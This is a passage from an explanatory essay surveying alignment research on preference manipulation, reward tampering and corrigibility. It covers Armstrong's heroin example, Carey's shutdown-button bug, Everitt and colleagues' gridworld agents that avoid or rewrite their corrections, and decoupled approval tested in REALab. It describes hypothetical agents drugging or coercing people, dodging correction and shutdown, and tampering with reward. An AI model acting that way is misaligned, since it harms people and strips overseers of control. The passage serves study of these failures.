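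| What the robot assumes about dosed answers | Its value for asking first | Its value for giving a dose and then asking | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are like any other answers | 1.8 | 1.8 | It has no preference between the two |
| 95% will be "yes", but each "yes" still counts as before | 1.8 | 2.61 | It gives the dose first |
| 95% will be "yes", and the answers carry no information | 1.8 | 1.5 | It asks first |

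The first robot may happen to give the dose, perhaps because the syringe is nearer than the questionnaire. The second plans deliberately to give it, because it calculates the expected value as 0.95 × 2.7 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 2.61. But only half of the people it ends up supplying want the drug, so the plan's actual expected value is 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.45, which is less than that of asking an honest question.

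The second robot is Shah's two-part design. It assigns a "yes" a probability of 0.95 when it plans and 0.5 when it updates, so no single set of beliefs could produce its behaviour, and it is not an optimal player of any assistance game. It is still a natural design to build. A company that trains an agent to score well on a separate reward model, and updates that model on feedback the agent can affect, has built something with the same two parts.

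### Heroin and strawberries

Armstrong answered at length in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. He saw no reason why only one part of a machine should be intelligent. Suppose the whole machine learns some plausible facts about people: that someone who has never taken heroin will usually refuse it, that someone who has just had some will usually want more, and that careful wording can reverse either answer, the refusal more easily than the request. Suppose it also still assumes that people know their own reward function and try to communicate it. It must then find a reward function under which all of these answers make sense.

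No settled desire fits the numbers above. Even a robot that was certain everyone wanted the drug would expect only 90% to say "yes", and 95% do. A hypothesis that fits better is that people don't want heroin if asked first, but do want it if they have already been given it. Once the robot finds that plausible, it can give people heroin and then satisfy the desire it has created, without any part of the machine tricking another. The robot doesn't have to run the experiment to reach this hypothesis, because a Bayesian who already knows how drugged people answer must already have an explanation for it. Armstrong points out that a cruder learner, one that ignored anything people said after being forced, would be safer here.

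Shah's partial defence was that an assistance game fixes the reward for the whole episode, so a person can't start without a desire for heroin and acquire one halfway through. Armstrong replied that people want food when they are hungry but not when they are full. This can be described as two alternating reward functions or as one fixed function that rewards food only when the person is hungry, and both descriptions recommend the same actions. Fixing the reward therefore excludes very little, because a fixed reward function can include any number of conditions.

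Another reader, Charlie Steiner, thought Armstrong's robot was doing ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with the person as an object of study. In an assistance game, the person is a partner who can say early on that they don't want heroin. Armstrong agreed that this makes the game slightly safer, but he thought the advantage would vanish with a very capable machine, which could predict when a person would object. He thought such a machine would also learn the general pattern that people can be pushed into endorsing things they would rather avoid, long before it had asked about each case.

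In Armstrong's other, gentler example, someone feels sick at the thought of strawberries. The machine knows that strawberries would become this person's favourite food after a few tries, so it argues mildly for a taste, and the person comes to like them. Most people would think this fine, but almost nobody would if the machine forced the person to take heroin, even though the person endorses the result afterwards in both cases. Armstrong suggests that for a very persuasive machine, arguing and forcing may be nearly the same act. The distinction has to come from the bridging law, and so from human judgements about which changes of preference are legitimate.

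Explicitly letting θ change doesn't solve this problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the human's preference to differ from round to round and judges a learning assistant by how well it and the human do together. It proves fundamental limits on learning to assist when an adversary picks each preference based on earlier rounds. Guarantees for preferences chosen in advance don't cover a person who acquires a taste from what the assistant has provided, because that person's preferences also depend on earlier rounds. Such a person isn't an adversary, though, and may be much easier to help than the worst case.

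### Rigging and compound rewards

The heroin hypothesis belongs to a wider class that Armstrong calls compound rewards, and these blur the line between rigging a learning process and simply doing one's job. Take the machine that must make cake or cause death depending on what its programmer says, and that bullies the programmer into saying "death". Let I_C be 1 if the programmer says "cake" and 0 otherwise, let I_D do the same for "death", and let R_C and R_D be the two reward functions. A second machine that learns nothing at all, and was built to maximise

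I_C · R_C + I_D · R_D,

will bully the programmer in exactly the same way. The first machine is rigging its learning, while the second is pursuing the only goal it has ever had.

For every learning process, including the child's, there is a fixed reward function under which an agent that learns nothing would choose the same policies as the learner.

Designers can't ban compound rewards as obviously sinister, because some create incentives we want. In Armstrong's example, a machine knows an operation would help a patient but may operate only with consent. Its reward is roughly the patient's health multiplied by 1 if the patient agrees and by 0 if not, so it has a reason to obtain agreement. We want a doctor to have that reason too, but the formula doesn't distinguish consent given freely from consent obtained by threats.

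By the end of the exchange, Shah and Armstrong disagreed less than they had seemed to. Shah said he had meant only that an optimal policy for an assistance game doesn't rig its learning relative to that game's prior. He agreed that updating as though people were rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe", and that assistance games don't come close to meeting at least one of Armstrong's challenges, apparently the one about people who learn new preferences. Armstrong agreed that rigging is impossible when the prior is over things the machine can't influence, but added that many processes only look like this. One example is a machine that starts with a 50–50 prior on cake and death and updates it on whatever the programmer says.

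So an assistance game removes one source of error but leaves the designers' bridging law unchanged. That seems a real gain, provided nobody mistakes it for a complete solution.

### Guards and smiles

A machine counts as learning properly even if it asks one of the two guards at random and believes the answer, so "learning" guarantees little by itself. *Learning and manipulating learning* explains that four combinations are possible before the machine asks, since the guard may be honest or lying and people may prefer cake or death. If the guard says "cake", two are left: an honest guard and a preference for cake, or a liar and a preference for death. The machine has ruled out half the possibilities without influencing which half.

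The mistake comes in the next step. If all four combinations were equally likely, the chance that people prefer cake is still 1/2 after the guard answers "cake", because an honest "cake" and a lying "cake" are equally probable. The machine takes the answer as the truth and puts the chance at 1. This is the drug example without the influence. The machine's belief averages 0.5 over many guards, so no check on its averages would reveal the fault, but half the time it serves the wrong thing with complete confidence.

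Koen Holtman, the reader who imagined a machine whose permanent goal, R_smile, is the amount its teacher smiles, was making a different point. The machine's probability for R_smile is 1 after every history, so no policy can change it and the process is unriggable. Suppose the teacher smiles for one hour a day when left in peace and for ten on a drug. Drugging the teacher multiplies the machine's reward by ten without changing the probability of R_smile.

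Unriggability limits a machine's control over *which* reward function it learns, but not over how much reward it gets from that function. Control over the amount is usually what makes a machine useful, because if the function is good, the machine is supposed to increase the reward. Holtman concluded that the mathematical property needs further constraints before it can properly be called unriggability. He suggested models that represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment, so that designers can specify which routes to reward must not pass through it. He also thought the problem predates machine learning and arises in any game where someone's rewards depend on a level of indirection.

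### Why watching for longer doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a robot that assumes nothing about people cannot work out from their behaviour both what they want and how badly they go about getting it. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. In their setup, the robot already knows the person's complete policy π, meaning what the person would do in any situation, and only has to find the right pair among those that satisfy p(R) = π.

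Too many pairs of preferences and planner fit the same behavior. Someone who refuses heroin may dislike it and act sensibly. They may have no preferences and a planner that produces refusals regardless. Or they may want heroin and have a planner that reliably picks the worst option. All three accounts predict the same behavior in every situation, so no further observation can show which is correct.

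The usual response in science is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be used to compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three silly pairs are hardly more complex than π:

- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π whatever it receives.
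- The person earns 1 for each thing they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the best immediate reward.
- The person loses 1 for each thing they in fact do, and the planner takes the worst immediate reward.

A realistic pair has to contain much more. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking of a high but irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner needs the size of that effect and of hundreds like it. Even if a simplicity rule found the realistic pair (p, R), it would barely favor it over the reversed pair (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite of everything and systematically fails to get it, because the reversed program is only two minus signs longer.

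The results about the silly pairs and the reversed pair are theorems, given a programming language in which short operations have short programs. The claim that realistic pairs are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions in a survey. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree when they guess one another's wishes and so must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and want designers to find a minimal set.

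One way to learn what a person wants is to examine their reasoning as well as their actions. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against a very confident Bob, and she calls. She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his manner, that his hand is stronger. She calls in either case, but an observer who could read the steps of her reasoning could tell which explanation was right. Reading those steps in a brain requires knowing what its internal symbols stand for, which is also a hard problem.

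They also use planners and rewards to describe manipulation. Suppose a robot can override a person, so that the person pursues some new goal R^a perfectly, and suppose the robot gives only a tiny probability ε to the idea that such a person truly wants R^a. Overriding is then worth

ε · V(R^a) + (1 − ε) · V(R),

where each V is what the overridden behaviour earns under that reward function. The robot gets to choose R^a, so it can look for a goal that is very easy to satisfy and does little harm by the original one. It can also choose R itself and turn the person into a flawless pursuer of their own wishes. For anyone less than perfectly rational, that beats leaving them alone. A robot that has learned the right reward function therefore still has a reason to take over, unless the reward function itself gives weight to people running their own lives.

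### How wrong the model can be

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of the human, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right answer. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when a person chooses differently from the way the learner assumes. Their results are partly discouraging and partly encouraging.

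A theorem shows that even a slightly wrong model of the person can lead to a large error in tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. However small a gap one allows between the real person and the assumed one, and whatever data the learner has, there is a possible person within that gap for whom the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible. In the paper's example, the learner sees a single action. The real person behaves as the learner assumes, except that under certain goals they are a billion times more likely to choose an action in a tiny interval around the one observed. If the interval is narrow enough, the two models of the person are almost identical, yet they support opposite conclusions about the person's goal from that one action.

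Such a person is very contrived, as Hong and colleagues say themselves, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall. Their good news rests on a condition called strong log-concavity, roughly that the probability of an action varies smoothly with the goal and has a single peak. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never turn them towards vanilla. Under this condition,

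average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the human,

where c measures how sharply the person's choices depend on their goal, and the error in the model is a standard distance between probability distributions (the KL divergence). Improving the model then lowers the ceiling on the error.

The researchers first tested this on simulated people in small grid worlds. Each grid had a modest reward nearby, a larger one of unknown size further away, and lava to avoid, and 30% of moves did not go as intended. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others cared too much about the near future. The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, in which the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Ten real players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had travelled far enough sideways. As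 the researchers made its model of these players more accurate, the learner's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, with no sign of a sudden failure.

This is encouraging for ordinary clumsiness but is much less informative about the heroin example. There, a dosed person's answer doesn't depend on what they want, so c would be zero and there would be no bound. The bound also averages the model's error over the situations people get into when acting alone, while a robot that acts can put them in situations they would never have reached alone. And Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one true reward, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

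In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate give necessary and sufficient conditions for the error to stay within a chosen threshold when behaviour departs from the assumed model. Their results cover the three usual models: optimality, noisy rationality, and causal entropy maximisation, which is related to noisy rationality. According to the earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the optimality model tolerates no misspecification, noisy rationality tolerates a good deal, and causal entropy maximisation falls between them.

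*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner that assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about how noisy people's choices are and still rank their options correctly. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. A learner that assumes very noisy choices infers a large difference in value, and one that assumes careful choices infers a small one, but both rank tea first. The 2022 paper finds that none of the three models tolerates a mistake about how the world responds to actions or how much people discount the future. Someone who takes 60 points today over 100 next year may just be impatient. A learner that assumes next year's points count for 90% of today's has to conclude that the 100-point prize is worth less than 67 points to them before discounting, and it will plan as if they don't much care for the prize.

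This is compatible with the finding by Hong and colleagues that the error grows only in proportion to the mistake about discounting. The 2022 paper is about when a wrong model does no harm to the learner's conclusions about which behaviour is best, while Hong and colleagues study how large the harm is. A slightly wrong discount rate can give a slightly wrong reward function, which may be good enough for some tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, but not for others, such as running a hospital.

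### A sign error and a shutdown button

One safeguard is to let people shut the robot down. In an assistance game, a shutdown order is evidence that the robot's plan is bad, so a robot unsure of the person's wishes has a reason to obey even without code that requires it to. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a bug in the robot's model can remove this reason.

In his game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It doesn't know that its formula might be wrong. It listens to the human and updates on θ exactly as it should, but this makes no difference, because 2 and 54 both exceed 1. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the loss is 50. Even if everything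 else goes as well as it possibly can, the average is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05,

and no advice from the human can make the game worth playing.

Adding an option to shut down after the risky move changes nothing, since the faulty robot expects a positive reward if it carries on. Hard-coding obedience helps because the human can ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown, which yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will take a route that avoids the button if it can, because it assumes that people occasionally give orders at random and that such an order could shut it down if it were near the button.

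Carey then tries giving the robot, on shutdown, the reward it expected from continuing. The human keeps control if avoiding the button gives the robot slightly less reward than passing it, but the −50 returns if avoiding the button gives it slightly more, perhaps because it can use the parts for something else.

Carey chose the sizes of the bug and the loss, so the example doesn't show how often real systems would behave like this. It does show why the earlier reassuring theorems don't apply. They assume that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct, but a shutdown button is meant for cases where an assumption like that has failed. Carey prefers systems that obey a shutdown order under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works.

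### Testing the person

If a robot cannot detect people's biases by watching them, it might run experiments on them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out when this succeeds. Its simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that pay off at unknown rates and learns from experience, but misperceives some of the results. An AI system sees only the choices and must judge whether the user is biased.

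With the simplest kind of bias, the robot can't tell from a person's behavior whether they are biased. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a diner remembers 10% of good meals as bad and 30% of bad meals as good. The diner's remembered rate of good meals is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. An unbiased diner at a restaurant that is good 60% of the time will always behave identically. Biechy and colleagues prove this in general, and the classifiers they trained on thousands of simulated histories were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

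With confirmation bias, the distortion depends on what the user already believes. It also does more damage. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by sticking to poor options. But this stubbornness makes them detectable. If the system forces an option to fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up, while a biased user keeps returning to it. After 16 forced failures in a row, an observer could tell the two types apart by their choices about 95% of the time. A milder version, in which the system spoils an option only when the user chooses it, took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced fewer failures, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1. The same test can be useless for detecting the simpler bias, for example when the user never mistakes a failure for a success.

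All of these users were simulated, and they fit the system's assumptions about what a biased user is like. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen consecutive failures would be far too disruptive for real users, that a user who sticks to an option may simply be right about it, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They say safe tests require consent, low stakes and verifiable counter-evidence. The system also has to interfere with what the source experiences to find out whether it can trust the signal, and a system allowed to do this for the sake of accuracy could also do it to pursue an easier goal.

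## A gridworld where the agent can avoid or rewrite its instructions

The agents in the earlier examples got themselves an easier goal through the people they asked. The child chose which parent to ask, and the robot gave someone a drug before asking what they wanted. An agent whose reward function is a program on a nearby computer can act more directly, by editing the program or avoiding the person who would have corrected it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) puts both options into a small gridworld and works out which kinds of agent would take them.

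The agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its user wants diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. Two numbers, θ_diamond and θ_rock, set the reward at each time step:

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each number is either +1 or −1. Both start with the wrong sign, so the agent earns a point for each rock and loses a point for each diamond. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Two other squares hold the numbers, and the number on a square changes sign each time the agent steps on it.

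The intended reward function has θ_diamond = +1 and θ_rock = −1, and so rewards what the user wants. The implemented reward function is the one in use at a given moment, with whatever values the two squares then hold. The observed reward is the number that the implemented function produces and the agent receives. If S_t is the state of the grid at time t, θ_t the pair of numbers in use at that time and θ* the intended pair, then

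observed reward = R(S_t; θ_t)

intended reward = R(S_t; θ*)

The user expects θ_t to match θ* soon, provided the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the number squares. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking conditions like these. An agent that walks around the user is therefore tampering, even though it touches nothing. Whether stepping on the squares counts as tampering depends on what they are for. If they were light switches, doing so would be harmless.

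### What a diagram can rule out

To find out which agents have a reason to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. For the standard agent, the diagram contains these two paths from the first action, A₁, to the next reward, R₂:

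A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → θ₂ → R₂

The agent earns reward along the upper path by changing the grid, for example by pushing a diamond, and along the lower path by changing the numbers.

An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about, meaning a reason to do so as a means to reward, only if it can cause that thing and the thing raises its reward. For both to hold, the diagram must contain a path of arrows from a decision, through that thing, to a reward. Without this path, the agent lacks the goal no matter how capable it is.

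The presence of a path proves much less than its absence, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. If the implemented function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the path through θ₂ would still be there, but the agent would gain nothing by using it. So a diagram can't establish that the agent has a motive. It can rule one out, but only if the designers were right to omit the arrows they left out.

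When a piece of information can affect the rewards only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that information is to make it more informative. This matters for agents that learn from a user.

### Four agents in the same grid

At time k, a standard agent tries to maximise all the reward it will observe up to the last step, m:

Σ R(S_t; θ_t), for t from k+1 to m.

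Since θ_t is inside the sum, the agent can raise the total by changing it. Its best policy is to set both numbers to +1 and then gather both rocks and diamonds. It can avoid the user and flip θ_diamond, or it can let the user correct both numbers and then flip θ_rock back. A visit to the user therefore doesn't show that the agent intends to follow the corrected instructions.

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent scores the future by the reward function it has now:

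Σ R(S_t; θ_k), for t from k+1 to m.

The agent can't change θ_k because it was set before the agent acted. If the numbers change later, though, the agent will start to maximise a different sum. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then spend the rest of the time clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of this agent, which differ in how they predict their own later actions.

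The considering agent takes into account that its later actions will be chosen to score well by whatever numbers are then in use. If it visits the user, it will go on to gather diamonds, which scores badly by its present numbers. It therefore walks round the user, leaves the number squares alone and gathers rocks. In the diagram, a path runs from its first action through θ₂ to its second action, and on to the rewards it currently optimizes.

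The ignoring agent plans as though all its later actions would serve θ_k, so it has no reason to protect or change the numbers. It sets off to gather rocks, and in this grid the user stands on the shortest path to them, so the agent walks over the user's square, replans with the corrected numbers and gathers diamonds. This success depends partly on the layout, because if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would never go there and would gather rocks to the end.

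A direct learner has no implemented reward function, at least in principle. It maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; θ*), for t from k+1 to m,

and treats what the user does as evidence about θ*. If it knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user first and then gathers diamonds. It doesn't learn from a source it knows to be unreliable. The counterfactual agent from the parents example also gathers diamonds, if its default policy is to go to the user and stay there.

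To compare the results, suppose that the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and that the goal area has room for all three.

| Agent | What it does | Final reward per step by the numbers in use | Final reward per step by the intended numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both numbers to +1 and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Considering | Avoids the user and gathers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
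| Ignoring | Meets the user on its way and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Direct learner | Goes to the user first and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

Judged by what the user wants, the considering agent does even worse than the standard one, because it protects a mistake. It would be the better choice if the numbers were right from the start but might later be changed by accident. The ignoring agent does not protect its numbers, so it is easier both to correct and to corrupt. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce ignoring agents, and that some variants of SARSA, a related method, may produce considering ones.

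Everitt and colleagues derive the best policy for each objective by argument, and leave it to later work to train agents and check these results.

### When the assumptions fail

If its reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the considering agent has no reason to influence the function except to preserve it. Each of these three conditions corresponds to an arrow missing from the diagram.

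A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. But if other agents can read it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate, much as a negotiator might sign a pledge in public.

The reward function is uninformative if the agent can't use it to learn how the world will respond to its actions. If it is informative, a considering agent may change a number in it just to see how the user reacts. For example, the user might come from the room where the spare diamonds are, which would reveal their location. The ignoring agent doesn't need the reward function to be uninformative, because it plans as though it will never see its later reward functions.

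A reward function is state-based if the reward at a given time depends on the state of the grid at that time and not on the numbers then in use. One such function gives an extra point whenever θ_diamond is +1. An agent that scores the future by this function has a reason to flip θ_diamond to +1, even though it judges everything by its present goal.

Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions may often hold only partly. They advise judging case by case how badly each one fails, which is sensible but leaves the designer a lot to work out.

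### An agent that needs to know

The direct learner needs similar assumptions about the data it gets from the user. When they hold, the data affects the rewards only through the agent's own actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative. This incentive can still lead to behavior the designer doesn't want, because an agent can also get information by cornering someone and demanding it.

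Suppose a direct learner in the grid above thinks it equally likely that the user wants diamonds and no rocks, or rocks and no diamonds. Before it asks, gathering the diamond is worth an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 per step, and gathering rocks also averages 0. Once it knows the answer, it can earn 1 per step if the user wants diamonds and 2 if the user wants rocks, for an average of 1.5. If the user is on the telephone and will be free in 20 steps, the agent loses an average of 20 × 1.5 = 30 points by waiting. Both reward functions it is considering count only rocks and diamonds, so neither penalizes snatching the telephone, and the agent gains by doing so.

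An uninfluenceable learning process stops the agent from steering the answer towards an easier goal, but not from speeding up its learning by bad means, such as Everitt and colleagues' example of forceful interrogation. If the agent's prior included the possibility that people dislike this treatment, the agent would weigh that against the 30 points. Threats may also make an answer less reliable and so less valuable to the agent, but the design itself doesn't guarantee either safeguard.

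The direct learner also depends on the designers' model of the human, and a wrong model may lead it to treat a real correction as noise. Everitt and colleagues suggest a hybrid that learns directly but ignores possible changes to its own learning process. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to resist.

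A programmer can also accidentally remove the advantage of direct learning by having the agent form a best guess of θ* from the data so far and score all its plans by that guess. The result is an ignoring agent, which assigns no value to visiting the user for the same reason that the sandwich drone assigned none to checking where its customer was. A direct learner has to score each imagined future by what it would have learned in that future.

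### Taping a diamond to the lens

Everitt and colleagues classify reward tampering by what the agent influences. An agent can tamper with the reward function by changing the reward program or its output, which is wireheading in the usual sense. The classic biological case is the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and forgot to eat and sleep. An agent can also tamper with the reward function by influencing the feedback that trains or updates the program, as it does when it avoids the user. Or it can leave the function unchanged and falsify the function's input. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

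In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Each time it steps on a certain square, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there wherever the agent goes. Another square adds fake rocks, and a fifth fake of either kind clears the view. A standard agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

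If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has a reason not to cover the lens, because it may need to see where it is going. Designers remove this deterrent when they give the reward function a separate camera.

One remedy is to let the reward depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, including whether it has visited the square with the fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward function can always avoid the problem if some fixed plan reliably does the task. In the grid, the function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, then goes right, then stops. But a designer who knew the right plan in this much detail could program the agent to follow it. A history-based reward also can't prevent the agent from tampering with the reward function, since the old function no longer determines the reward once the agent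 has replaced it.

Another remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on what the camera shows. An agent that plans ahead needs a predictive model, and in the grid this model has to keep track of the real diamonds because the agent may later clear its view and see them again. The agent can therefore change what the camera shows without changing its beliefs about the diamonds.

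For this to work, the reward function must be able to interpret the agent's beliefs. Suppose the model records 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area, and 10% that it isn't, as (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that uses the first number will reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account will try to protect its model from them, while one that ignores them won't. The agent's observations must also sometimes show whether the task is going well, because its beliefs can't contain more information than it has received.

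Designers can combine these remedies, for example by giving an ignoring agent a belief-based reward. Under the assumptions, this agent has no reason to tamper with the reward function or its input. It will still pursue whatever the function rewards, and Everitt and colleagues say they leave the problem of specifying a good reward function unsolved.

### Learning from a reward that may be false

The remedies so far assume that the designers know which part of the machinery the agent might influence. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had earlier studied an agent that knows only that its reward might be wrong somewhere. In their model, each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns it into what the agent sees:

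observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s).

It doesn't matter whether the corruption comes from tampering, a broken sensor or a badly written rule. In a boat-racing game, for instance, an agent scored highly by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, but it lost every race.

Without further assumptions, the agent has almost no way to tell true rewards from false ones. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot receives the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, perhaps because the water short-circuits a sensor. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes. In one possible world, the true reward is 0 for the shower and 0.8 for cakes. In another, it is 1 for the shower and 0.2 for cakes, because baking gives a false reading. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds.

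Over 100 steps, a robot that always bakes earns 80 in the first world and 20 in the second, while a robot that always showers earns 0 and 100. A robot that bakes for a fraction p of the time falls short of the best possible total by 80(1 − p) in the first world and by 80p in the second. Its worst-case loss is therefore at least 40, half the worst policy's loss of 80. The general theorem has the same form. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst policy.

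The proof uses the same trick. For any true reward function, subtract each reward from 1 and adjust the corruption so that the readings stay the same. The true rewards in the two worlds then add up to 1 at every step, so whatever a policy gains in one it loses in the other. (Armstrong and Mindermann's person who wants the opposite of everything and always fails to get it is a close relative.)

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that an agent that aims at the true reward and treats the readings only as evidence can, in the worst case, do as badly as one that tries to maximize the readings. This holds even in an easy world where high rewards are plentiful and at most two states are corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles on the state whose reading seems the best evidence of a high true reward. With ten possibly corrupt states, there is a world consistent with the same readings in which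 that state is worth 0.1 and another is worth 1, so the agent loses 0.9 at every step. The result doesn't mean that such worlds are common.

The difficulty is that the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false readings. If A shows 0 for itself and B shows 1 for itself, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). But if the agent can check both rewards from either state, and gets (0, 1) each time, then (0, 1) must be correct, because at least one of the states is reliable. More generally, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number that may be corrupt. In the second case, the majority reading is correct. The 2017 paper calls this decoupled feedback, and its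 examples include stories, and human evaluations that the agent receives once it is back in the laboratory.

Assistance games meet these conditions only in part, because the robot mostly learns from a person's actions about what can happen next from its current state. One example has two states, and in one of them the robot always sees the human choose the action that favours staying there. Either the human prefers that state or the robot's sensors misread people in it, and both explanations predict the same observations. A robot that thinks sensor faults are unlikely will stay there permanently, and may be wrong to do so. This example is much more contrived than the one with the robot in the shower, so assistance games may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learning.

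When better evidence isn't available, an agent can limit the damage from corrupt readings by quantilising, which means picking at random from all the states with a high reading instead of going to the highest. For the robot, most of those states wouldn't involve the shower. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the agent can stay wherever it likes in a world with plenty of high rewards, it loses at most about 0.06 reward per step.

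### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method based on decoupled feedback. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, given its long-term consequences, instead of rewarding results. The agent then only has to choose the action with the highest expected rating at each step, so it has no reason to work towards a later chance to tamper unless the supervisor approves of the steps that lead there.

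This alone doesn't stop an agent from tampering if it can do so in a single step. Suppose an agent can either do its work, which the supervisor rates at 1, or push a button, which the supervisor rates at 0 but which adds 10 to any rating the agent then receives. If the agent receives a rating only for the action it has just taken, it gets 1 for working and 10 for pushing the button.

Under decoupled approval, the agent asks about one action while taking another:

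1. The agent draws an action a from its policy and, separately, draws a query k from the same policy.
2. It performs a and asks the supervisor to rate k.
3. It receives the rating of k, plus any corruption that a has caused.
4. It makes k more likely in future if the rating is high, and learns nothing directly about a.

One version uses policy gradients, a standard method for adjusting a policy in small steps. It changes the policy's parameters by α · d · ∇ log π(k | s), where d is the rating as received and α is the step size.

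If the agent pushes the button with probability p, a query about work now scores 1 + 10p on average and a query about the button scores 0 + 10p. The button still inflates both ratings, but by the same amount, so work is always ahead by 1, as it should be. Uesato and colleagues prove that whenever corruption adds the same amount to every query in a given state, the average update is the same as it would be without corruption.

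They acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. Suppose that pushing the button adds 10 only to ratings of the button. Queries about work then score 1 and queries about the button score 10p on average, so the agent learns to push the button if p is above 0.1 and to leave it alone if p is below that. This fits their suggestion that the method might still work as long as the agent rarely tries actions that raise their own ratings.

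Uesato and colleagues tested the method in *REALab* (2020), a platform for simulated worlds in which the agent can interfere with its own feedback. Each piece of feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks in the room, which the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to unlock the door to a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

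| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
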